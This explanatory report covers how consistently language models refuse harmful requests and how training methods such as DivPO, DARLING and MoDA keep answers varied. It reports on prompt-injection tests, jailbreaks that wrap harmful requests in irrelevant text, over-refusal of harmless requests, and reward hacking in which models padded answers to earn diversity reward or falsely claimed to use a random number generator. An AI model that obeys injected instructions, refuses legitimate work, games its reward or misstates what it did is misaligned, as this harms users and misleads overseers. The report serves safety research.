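Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often small open models respond inconsistently to the same request. The study used 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections and four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model then labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

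Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that have the most common label. For example, twelve refusals, five partial answers and three full ones give an index of 0.6. A prompt "flips" if its responses don't all have the same label.

| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Over all 20 responses | Share of responses that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
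| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |

The figures for single temperatures come from five responses per prompt, so they would probably be higher with 20. Gemma was the most stable model but refused least often, and Qwen 3 refused most often but was among the least stable.

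A model can be stable and still unsafe, because one that always complies has a perfect index of 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its index is below 0.8, so a prompt that a model refuses 16 of 20 times and fully answers the other four still counts as stable. For a dangerous request, the chance of any harmful answer matters more than the most common label.

Much of the instability came from copyright requests. In an analysis that sorted prompts by keyword, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models do not consistently classify reproducing copyrighted text as harmful. Instability on these requests is much less worrying than on requests for weapon instructions.

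Some flips are also between a full refusal and a cautious partial answer. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted them as compliance. The 11.4% figure is the closest measure of harmful variability if the partial answers were safe.

The judges were imperfect too. Larsen compared two of them on responses from two of the models, and the judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Counting only the responses they agreed on lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. At temperature 0, at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips came from the judge alone, because it gave different labels to identical texts.

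Larsen tested only finished models, so the study doesn't show whether preference tuning made their decisions more or less stable.

### What developers report about frontier models

Developers of the largest models mostly publish averages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes a test of 61 malicious coding requests. Anthropic ran each request ten times, and the model refused 90.3% of the time, which leaves about 59 failures in 610 runs. The same average could result from as few as six requests that the model nearly always carried out, or from 59 that it carried out once each.

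The card gives more detail on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the hidden instructions in only 0.3% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same 0.3% risk, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one success, so the failures were concentrated in a few scenarios. The attempts used different attacks, so they don't isolate random variation between answers to one prompt. But developers could report both figures for harmful requests too, since an average alone doesn't show how failures are distributed.

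OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is also an average. On its page about ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, so it introduces harder prompts. Repeated sampling could make an old test informative again, because models with refusal rates of 99.9% and 99.99% perform almost identically on one attempt but have very different chances of failing to refuse at least once in 1,000.

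### Training for the same response to altered requests

A model may refuse a plain harmful request but comply when the user adds irrelevant text around it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond the same way to both versions. They collected cases where a model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, then compared three kinds of training.

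Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is a form of SFT that trains the model to answer the altered request with its own refusal of the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal computations on the altered request resemble those on the plain one. DPO, the only one of the three methods that is preference tuning, trains the model to prefer the refusal to its own harmful response.

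| Model and training | Harmful answers to altered requests | Harmless look-alike requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B, before | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, DPO | 1.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 3.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 13.5% | 95.2% |

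DPO nearly eliminated harmful answers in both models. It also made Gemini refuse about a third of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Gemma's rate of answering such requests fell by about five percentage points, which could be chance because there were only about 100 harmless prompts. DPO therefore does not always cause a large loss of helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues did not train the models on examples of answering harmless look-alikes, and they expect that adding some would reduce the needless refusals.

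These figures measure consistency between versions of a request, not between repeated answers to one version. The only evidence about how much responses vary is a qualitative comparison, in which Irpan and colleagues found that ACT's refusals contained more explanation than BCT's. They suggest that BCT may lower the entropy of responses because it trains on exact wording. They also warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if its response to the plain request is harmful, so they kept only cases where the model had refused that request.

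### Written policies and leftover uncertainty

Another approach teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and a response. SFT then trains a model on that reasoning and response without showing it the policy, so it has to learn the rules. Reinforcement learning usually follows, with a reward model scoring the responses.

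In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied the method to six small models and sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many of the prompts that produced an unsafe response still got a safe one more than half the time, so the models had learned to refuse these requests, but not reliably.

Unsafe responses also stayed closer to the model's predictions from before safety training. This fits the odds formula, in which tuning makes the reference model's harmful answers less likely but never impossible. To reduce the remaining risk, Pathmanathan and Huang generate eight responses and choose the one whose internal representation least resembles the original model's. This cut the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks after SFT, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. Because the method is applied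 at inference time, the gain shows how much inconsistency remained after training.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports better results from reinforcement learning than from SFT alone. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests more often in nearly all the categories tested and kept its reasoning ability. A higher refusal rate reduces the risk on each attempt, but it doesn't measure how the remaining failures are distributed across prompts.

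### Safe partial answers

A model that must either comply or refuse can change its decision when a user rewords a request, even if the information requested is the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus on whether its output is safe instead of on what the user seems to intend. If a user asks how car thieves work, for example, the policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no usable instructions.

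SFT first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where s is the response's safety and h its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives to the original request. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, and dangerous instructions with a safety score of 0 earn nothing.

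This reward can make the safety decision consistent without making the wording uniform. Two equally safe and helpful overviews receive the same reward, so by the odds formula, tuning leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The reward's weakness is that helpfulness can outweigh a minor violation. A response with a safety score of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 1 receives 0.5, more than a fully safe response with a helpfulness of 0.4.

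Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on otherwise matched models. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and graded four responses to each. Safe-completion training improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The models differed in both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

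The failures also became less severe, which matters when someone can ask repeatedly and use the worst response. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older, refusal-trained o3. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but severity also fell in the matched models. Yuan and colleagues report average scores over the four responses, but not how often the same prompt received both safe and unsafe responses.

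### A stable decision in different words

A refusal can be brief or detailed and can offer a helpline, safety information or a legal alternative. These differences are useful diversity as long as every response withholds the dangerous content. Ordinary measures of spread can mislead here, as two sets of ten responses show.

| Ten responses to a dangerous request | Entropy over kinds of response | Entropy over safe and unsafe |
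|---|---|---|
| Five offer a helpline, three safety information, two a legal alternative | 1.03 | 0 |
| Nine give the same refusal, one gives dangerous instructions | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second set varies less overall but is the only dangerous one. A test should therefore check whether each response is safe before measuring how much the safe ones differ.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations during use, aiming to make refusals more explanatory and constructive while keeping the decision to refuse. Preference tuning could also pursue this goal by rewarding useful refusals above bare ones.

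### When the stable answer is a needless refusal

A model can also become perfectly consistent by refusing every borderline request. If it refuses a parent's question about painkillers half the time, the parent can ask again and will probably get help within a few attempts. If training makes the model always refuse, asking again won't help, so the added consistency makes the model less helpful without necessarily making it safer.

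*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about safety policies that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". A model trained to assess the user's intent answered the same request. Larger models can also face this trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

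*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can reject harmless requests even when all their safety training examples are labeled correctly. It describes two main groups of remedies. One changes training to draw a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless requests, for example by having the model contrast them before safety training begins. The other adjusts the model's activations during use.

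A model can refuse harmful requests more reliably while still answering nearly all benign ones. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, adding the instructions used on its consumer site raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, while needless refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0% to 0.34%. These instructions are applied at inference time, so the improvement isn't evidence for preference tuning.

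## Rewarding answers that are both good and different

A developer who has made refusals reliable still needs the model to offer different stories and ideas. Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, encourages variety by changing the weights in the training objective. Other methods change the training pairs or the rewards to favor answers that differ from others sampled for the same prompt.

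These methods increase variety on creative prompts, often without lowering measured quality. There is much less evidence about how they affect factual answers and refusals. Of the four main examples (DivPO, DARLING, MoDA and CreativeInstruct), only MoDA was published with a test of factual accuracy on the same model that gave the more varied answers. None was published with a test of refusals or unsafe output.

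### Preferring the rare good answer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only how DPO picks its training pairs. In their method, DivPO, the model writes a pool of answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. A setting called ρ sets which answers count as good or bad. At ρ = 30%, good answers score in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and bad answers score in the bottom 30%. DivPO takes the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most common bad answer as the rejected one.

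Suppose the model writes six lighthouse stories.

| Story | Reward | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper sees a ghost ship | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Keeper's daughter rescues a sailor | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Couple turn the lighthouse into a bakery | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Ghost ship, with a muddled ending | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Storm, with no ending | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the first story to the last. The scores span 0.60, so at ρ = 30% stories above 0.72 count as good and those below 0.48 as bad. DivPO trains the model to prefer the bakery story to the muddled ghost ship story, which moves it away from its most common plot as well as from bad writing. The unrelated sentences are as rare as the bakery story, but they score too low to be the preferred answer. At ρ = 10%, the rescue story would be preferred, and at 0% the pair would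 be the same as in DPO.

The same rule can reward a wrong answer to a factual question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. Most answers name Canberra and score 0.9, a rare one names Sydney and scores 0.7, and a rambling one scores 0.3. At ρ = 30%, the cutoff is 0.72, so Sydney falls just below it. At 40%, the cutoff drops to 0.66, and DivPO trains the model to prefer Sydney because it is the rarest answer above the cutoff.

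Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In their first test, they used a single prompt to ask for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before their training, the model produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. To measure diversity over 10,000 outputs, they divided the number of different names, cities or jobs by the number of correctly formatted answers.

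| Training | Average diversity | Correct format | Reward model's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DPO, new pairs at every step | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, new pairs at every step | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

In the DivPO rows, word frequency determines which answers count as unusual, though the method can also use an answer's probability or another model's judgment. Generating new preference pairs at every step made the collapse under DPO worse, because a model that has narrowed then trains on its own narrower answers. With DivPO, generating new pairs increased diversity. All this training used a single prompt, the same one the test repeated, so the result doesn't show that the model became more varied in general.

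In the second test, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. They used 5,000 titles for training, then tested the model on 1,000 titles it had not been trained on. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and a 6.4% lower quality score. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 16 from the DivPO model contained 58, with the same average quality.

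The gain was smaller for whole stories. The original Llama model turned each list into a paragraph, and the number of distinct words rose from 708 with DPO's lists to 814 with DivPO's. The quality score fell slightly, from 0.164 to 0.160. The DivPO model supplied only the keywords, so this test shows that varied prompts lead to varied stories, not that DivPO taught a model to write varied stories. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test factual accuracy, refusals or unsafe output.

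In a later paper, *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) sample answers from a base model and its post-trained version, and also have the post-trained version rewrite the base model's answers. They filter the candidates for safety and instruction-following, then build DPO pairs that favor answers adding something different. Filtering first is sensible because a dangerous answer that has been removed can't be favored for being rare. But the filter controls only the training data, so the model's refusals after training still need to be tested separately.

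### Multiplying quality by distinctness

DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, changes the reward in GRPO. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a classifier to decide which answers in a group mean the same thing. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

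quality × distinctness

Suppose that in a group of five lighthouse stories, three are about a ghost ship, one is about the bakery and one is a string of unrelated sentences. Each ghost-ship story differs from two of the other four, so its distinctness is 0.5. The other two stories each differ from all four others, so they score 1. DARLING subtracts the group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing can magnify small, noisy differences between rewards.

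| Story | Quality | Distinctness | Training signal from quality alone | Product | Training signal from product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost ship, three versions | 0.9 each | 0.5 each | +0.18 each | 0.45 each | 0 each |
| Bakery | 0.8 | 1 | +0.08 | 0.80 | +0.35 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.1 | 1 | −0.62 | 0.10 | −0.35 |

When the reward is quality alone, training favors the ghost ship over the bakery. Multiplying quality by distinctness makes training strongly favor the bakery and neither favor nor disfavor the ghost ship. The unrelated sentences get the maximum distinctness score of 1, but their quality score is 0.1, so their reward is only 0.1.

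Adding the quality and distinctness scores protects less against nonsense than multiplying them. If the reward were quality plus three times distinctness, the unrelated sentences would earn 3.1 and each ghost-ship story 2.4, so training would favor nonsense over a good but common story. The result depends on the scale of the scores, though. When Li and colleagues put both scores on a common scale before adding them, the trained model did nearly as well as with multiplication.

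They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both already post-trained, on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A reward model scored quality during training. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and the writing score is based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's comparisons of creative writing samples. The last column counts functionally different answers on *NoveltyBench*.

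| Model and training | Win rate | Writing score | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

GRPO improved the 8B model's answers but removed more than half of their variety, while DARLING improved them more and kept the variety. This is strong evidence that preference tuning doesn't have to narrow creative output, because each comparison starts from the same model and uses the same prompts. The diversity figures may somewhat overstate DARLING's diversity, since its classifier was trained on the same human labels as *NoveltyBench*'s classifier.

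Li and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, refusals or unsafe output on these models. Their closest test used hard maths and coding prompts, on which a judge preferred the 8B model's answers to a baseline's 31.1% of the time after DARLING and 33.9% after GRPO. The difference is within the margin of error.

The DARLING examples contain a factual problem. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original 70B model answered 53 all four times. After DARLING, it gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three of the four answers it also claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. This was false, because the model was only generating text. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the original model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model named three different shops but explained each choice at length, although the prompt had told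 it to leave out the reasoning.

### Why right answers lose credit

DARLING lowers an answer's reward for repeating other answers, even when the answers should agree. Suppose four of five answers to the question about Australia's capital name Canberra and score 0.9 for quality, while the fifth names Sydney and scores 0.7. Each Canberra answer differs from only one of the other four, so its reward is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23. The Sydney answer differs from all the others and keeps its full 0.7, so training makes it more likely. To prevent this, the reward model would have to score Sydney below about 0.23. If all five answers named Canberra, their rewards would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

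WildChat includes ordinary questions, so this could have happened during training, but Li and colleagues don't report whether it did. DARLING would need a judge that can identify which differences are useful for each kind of task.

The problem disappears when a program checks the answers and gives wrong ones a quality of zero. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on maths problems this way, using a classifier to identify different solution strategies. The 4B model solved 26.9% of competition problems on the first attempt after DARLING and 23.4% after GRPO. With 128 attempts per problem, the figures were 61.0% and 53.4%. This isn't preference tuning, but it shows that rewarding variety needn't reduce accuracy if wrong answers get no reward.

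### Numbered roles and a quality gate

MoDA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), adds a way to turn the variety off. During training, the same model receives six copies of a prompt, each with an instruction such as "You are role 1". The roles have numbers but no personalities, and the model learns to make each role's answer unlike the others. After training, users include a role number if they want variety and leave it out if they want a single answer.

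The reward has three parts:

quality term + 100 × gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties

The gate is 1 if an answer meets a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The original model answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction α of the gap between the average and the highest. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4), or 3. A new answer that scores 2.5 then gets no credit for being different, while one that scores 3.5 gets full credit, even though it is below the original model's average of 4.

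The distance is half of one minus the cosine similarity between embeddings, so an answer whose nearest neighbor has a similarity of 0.6 gets a distance of 0.2. Using the nearest answer instead of the average stops two near-copies from being rewarded for their distance from the rest of the group. The quality term still encourages the model to improve poor answers, and the penalties discourage excessive length, formatting errors and switching languages.

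The experiments used Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B, with 8,000 general instructions and 2,000 open-ended requests as training prompts. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning. Its first column shows the Vendi score for ten answers to each of 100 open-ended requests.

| Training | Effective answers out of 10 | *NoveltyBench* quality | TruthfulQA accuracy | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
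|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 4.58 | 22.2% | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 2.86 | 4.87 | 37.7% | 66.2% |
| DARLING, same prompts | 2.33 | 5.24 | 52.4% | 57.9% |
| MoDA | 4.40 | 5.47 | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The version closest to ordinary GRPO was trained with the roles and the quality term but no diversity reward. It had 1.82 effective answers and an average accuracy of 63.2%, both almost unchanged from the original model. The gains therefore depend on the diversity reward.

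MoDA comes closer than the other methods to the fair test described at the start of this report, because one model gave both the varied answers and the accurate ones. But accuracy was measured on prompts without role numbers and variety on prompts with them. In a separate comparison with role numbers, average accuracy was 71.6%. MoDA had only 2.69 effective answers there, perhaps because the models trained for half as long, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy holds up at 4.40 effective answers.

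Some of the accuracy gains are also suspiciously large. GLM-4-9B went from 21.8% to 84.9% on the GSM8K maths problems and from 35% to 83% on general knowledge. A small amount of preference tuning is unlikely to have taught it that much, so the original model probably lost many points because of how it formatted its answers. On TruthfulQA, GLM's accuracy fell from 44.8% to 34.5%, while Llama's rose by only about one point.

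Factual variability also remained across repeated answers. In the Qwen3-8B test, the MoDA-trained model was right on TruthfulQA 57.9% of the time with one answer, but at least one of five answers was right for 86.5% of the questions. The two figures would be the same if the model were always right or always wrong on a given question, so it must have given both right and wrong answers to more than a quarter of them, even without role numbers. The gap between the figures was 33 points before training and 29 after, so MoDA raised accuracy much more than it improved consistency.

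*Forty Shades of Blue* lists output that is varied but unsafe or misleading as a risk and suggests extra safeguards, but it reports no test of refusals or harmful answers. Such a test would need to cover each role separately, because if one of six roles learned to answer dangerous requests, a check without role numbers would miss it, while a person who tried all six would find it.

### A supervised comparison

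*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, so it shows what imitation alone can do. It builds on an earlier method, BACo, which combines a base model's variety with its post-trained version's quality by using tokens from both in the same text. BACo takes the next token from the base model where that token is uncertain, and from the post-trained model where it is more predictable or is punctuation.

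*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which presents BACo, argues for combining models at inference time partly because methods that change a model's own output distribution can weaken its safety and helpfulness. Sahu and colleagues, however, trained a single model to imitate the combination. They used BACo to answer 4,000 writing prompts three times each, placed special markers around the passages that came from the base model, and trained the post-trained model on the resulting 12,000 texts. The finished model inserts the markers itself, which determines where it writes more freely.

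They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on story prompts. Besides the Vendi score, they used a measure of plot structure. GPT-5 mini represents each story as a graph of characters, places and events, then estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another, relative to the size of the larger graph. This measure depends on the order of events but not on the wording. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including CrPO, a preference-tuning method that rewards creativity.

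| Version | Vendi score | Structural difference | Writing quality, 1–10 | Relevance to prompt, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post-trained model | 2.91 | 0.366 | 5.93 | 3.99 |
| CrPO | 3.85 | 0.514 | 6.09 | 3.09 |
| Same BACo texts, no markers | 3.98 | 0.523 | 5.85 | 3.42 |
| CreativeInstruct | 4.75 | 0.545 | 6.65 | 3.39 |

CreativeInstruct did best on variety and writing quality, but all three trained versions followed the prompt less closely than the original model. The largest model, Qwen3 32B, gained least. Its structural difference rose only from 0.466 to 0.478, while its writing quality fell from 7.39 to 6.32. CrPO's results for Llama show that preference tuning can also produce more varied plots, with a similar loss of relevance.

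Sahu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on maths with GRPO, starting from either the original model or CreativeInstruct. On the MATH problems, accuracy rose by 3.5 points in both cases, so starting from the more varied model gave no extra benefit. On the AMC problems, accuracy rose by 5 points when training started from CreativeInstruct and by less than 1 when it started from the original. They ran no other tests outside creative writing and did not measure factual accuracy, refusals or unsafe output, so their results don't show whether imitating a base model's passages weakens safety training.

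### Is the new variety real?

A model rewarded for being different may learn to look different in ways no user wants. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On maths problems, the model learned to add comments after its final answer about how hard the problem was and what it had learned. The comments earned reward because they were new text. Accuracy on the first attempt fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO. On chat prompts, this model gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with DARLING's 5.49, although judges rated the two about equally for quality.

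Embedding distance is harder to exploit, but models still can. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, MoDA's answers to the open-ended requests had a Vendi score of 9.04 out of 10 and an average cosine similarity of about 0.09. Ten answers to the same request should be more alike than that, if only because they share a topic. On *NoveltyBench*, the same model's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. It had passed the quality gate during training, so the gate may have been too lenient. GLM-4-9B learned to add openings such as "As a model", and removing them recovered only part of its lost quality.

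Individual examples are mixed too. MoDA named 40 shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 before training, which helps someone who wants a list. But when asked for a reply to the chess opening 1. b3, one role proposed a move for White when it was Black's turn. The original model always chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* when asked to name a well-received book. MoDA's six roles named six books, but four of the titles contained "night" or "midnight".

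*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* raises a broader version of this objection. It examines two features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening, and finds that both still become less varied in models trained to preserve diversity. For example, ten stories can have different characters, settings and vocabulary but all open with the weather and move from grief to hope. Word counts would not detect this repetition, and embedding distance might not either.

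Better measures answer part of the objection. DARLING's classifier agreed with human judgments on 78% of held-out pairs, so a model could still learn to produce differences that the classifier accepts and people don't. The structural measure in CreativeInstruct is harder to satisfy by rewording alone. Sahu and colleagues tested it on story pairs they had altered by replacing words or reversing events, and it ranked the changes slightly better than embedding distance did. They did not test it against human judgments of plots.

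Tests designed for a particular task can measure whether the alternatives are good. On HypoBench, where models propose explanations for patterns in data, MoDA raised the effective number of answers from 1.91 to 4.91, while the quality score, which covers clarity, novelty and plausibility, fell from 4.03 to 3.80 out of 5. That is a small loss for a researcher who wants several hypotheses to investigate. On PreScience, where models propose a follow-up to earlier research, MoDA barely increased variety. DARLING raised the effective number of answers from 1.94 to 4.73, but its quality score dropped from 4.25 to 2.33 out of 10. However, PreScience measures quality by resemblance to the paper that scientists actually wrote, so a good proposal for a different study would also score badly.

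Only CreativeInstruct had people compare whole sets of answers. For each of 50 prompts, three annotators compared five stories from the original Llama 3.1 8B with five from the CreativeInstruct version. They judged the CreativeInstruct stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%. The lead in diversity was small enough to be chance, although the Vendi score had risen by 63%. The annotators disagreed so much about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those ratings out and relied on automatic scores.

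## Switching variety on by prompt or label

Instead of training a model to vary its answers all the time, a developer can keep one stable default and add variety on request, using an instruction, a label or a short plan. MoDA's numbered roles work this way, but the model must be trained to use them. Verbalized Sampling needs no training, and it came from a study of why preference tuning makes a model's default answers less varied.

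### A taste for typical text

The earlier lighthouse example gave the most typical plot an unearned bonus, on the guess that annotators like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested that guess in *Verbalized Sampling* and call the effect typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, and raters had scored them as equally correct. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under a base model, then checked which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of the higher rating. The figure was nearly the same with Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5 as the base model.

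In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more typical one roughly 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of these datasets, so the preference for typical answers isn't limited to human judges.

When two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organized, and raters would be right to reward that. The HelpSteer result therefore probably overstates how much raters favor answers just for being typical. But even a small bias of this kind matters, because tuning with a small β magnifies it.

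Typicality bias also can't explain the whole loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each training stage of Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 70B. They scored diversity as the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage. With an ordinary request, the score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT, which uses no preference pairs, and then to 10.8% after DPO.

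### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method, not preference tuning. The prompt asks for five stories instead of one, with a probability for each, and tells the model to sample them from the full distribution of possible answers. Another version asks for answers from the tails of that distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. Users can generally make creative answers more varied by lowering that limit.

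With this kind of prompt, Tulu's diversity score stayed at around 30% through SFT and DPO, even though DPO halved the variety of its single answers. Preference tuning therefore narrowed this model's default answers, but the model could still list varied ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. On average, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary requests. The table shows the results for poems, with diversity first in each cell, followed by a quality score out of 100 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

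| Model | One poem per request | Plain list of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6, 68.6 | 10.6, 65.6 | 15.2, 63.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2, 61.4 | 21.4, 60.6 | 22.4, 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4, 65.6 | 22.2, 66.4 | 28.2, 65.0 |
| o3 | 13.2, 77.0 | 26.8, 76.9 | 26.0, 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4, 48.7 | 24.2, 41.5 | 28.0, 41.5 |

The probabilities don't always add much, since a plain list did about as well for Claude and o3. Quality held up in the stronger models except GPT-4.1, while Llama's quality score fell by seven points.

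People who rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) noticed the difference too. For jokes, the average rose from 1.83 with single requests to 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities. For stories, where raters compared plots, the plain list barely changed the average (from 2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. Each average comes from only 30 pairs.

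### Why a list can hold more than single answers

A model writing a single story has no record of the stories it wrote in other conversations. If a ghost ship is the most probable plot for a prompt, it is the most probable plot every time. When the prompt asks for a list of five different stories, the earlier stories are part of the text the model is continuing, so a second ghost ship is unlikely. Even a model so collapsed that it always writes the same list can therefore offer five plots instead of one.

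*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents the same gap. On prompts where every option should be equally likely, more than 94% of separate calls gave the same option. The scores of competing options sometimes differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature can't fix this, because doubling it would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

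Stated probabilities can also add information to a plain list. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list all the US states with a probability for each, then compared those probabilities with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence was 0.12, versus 0.44 for a plain list, which gives every state an equal share. Separate requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

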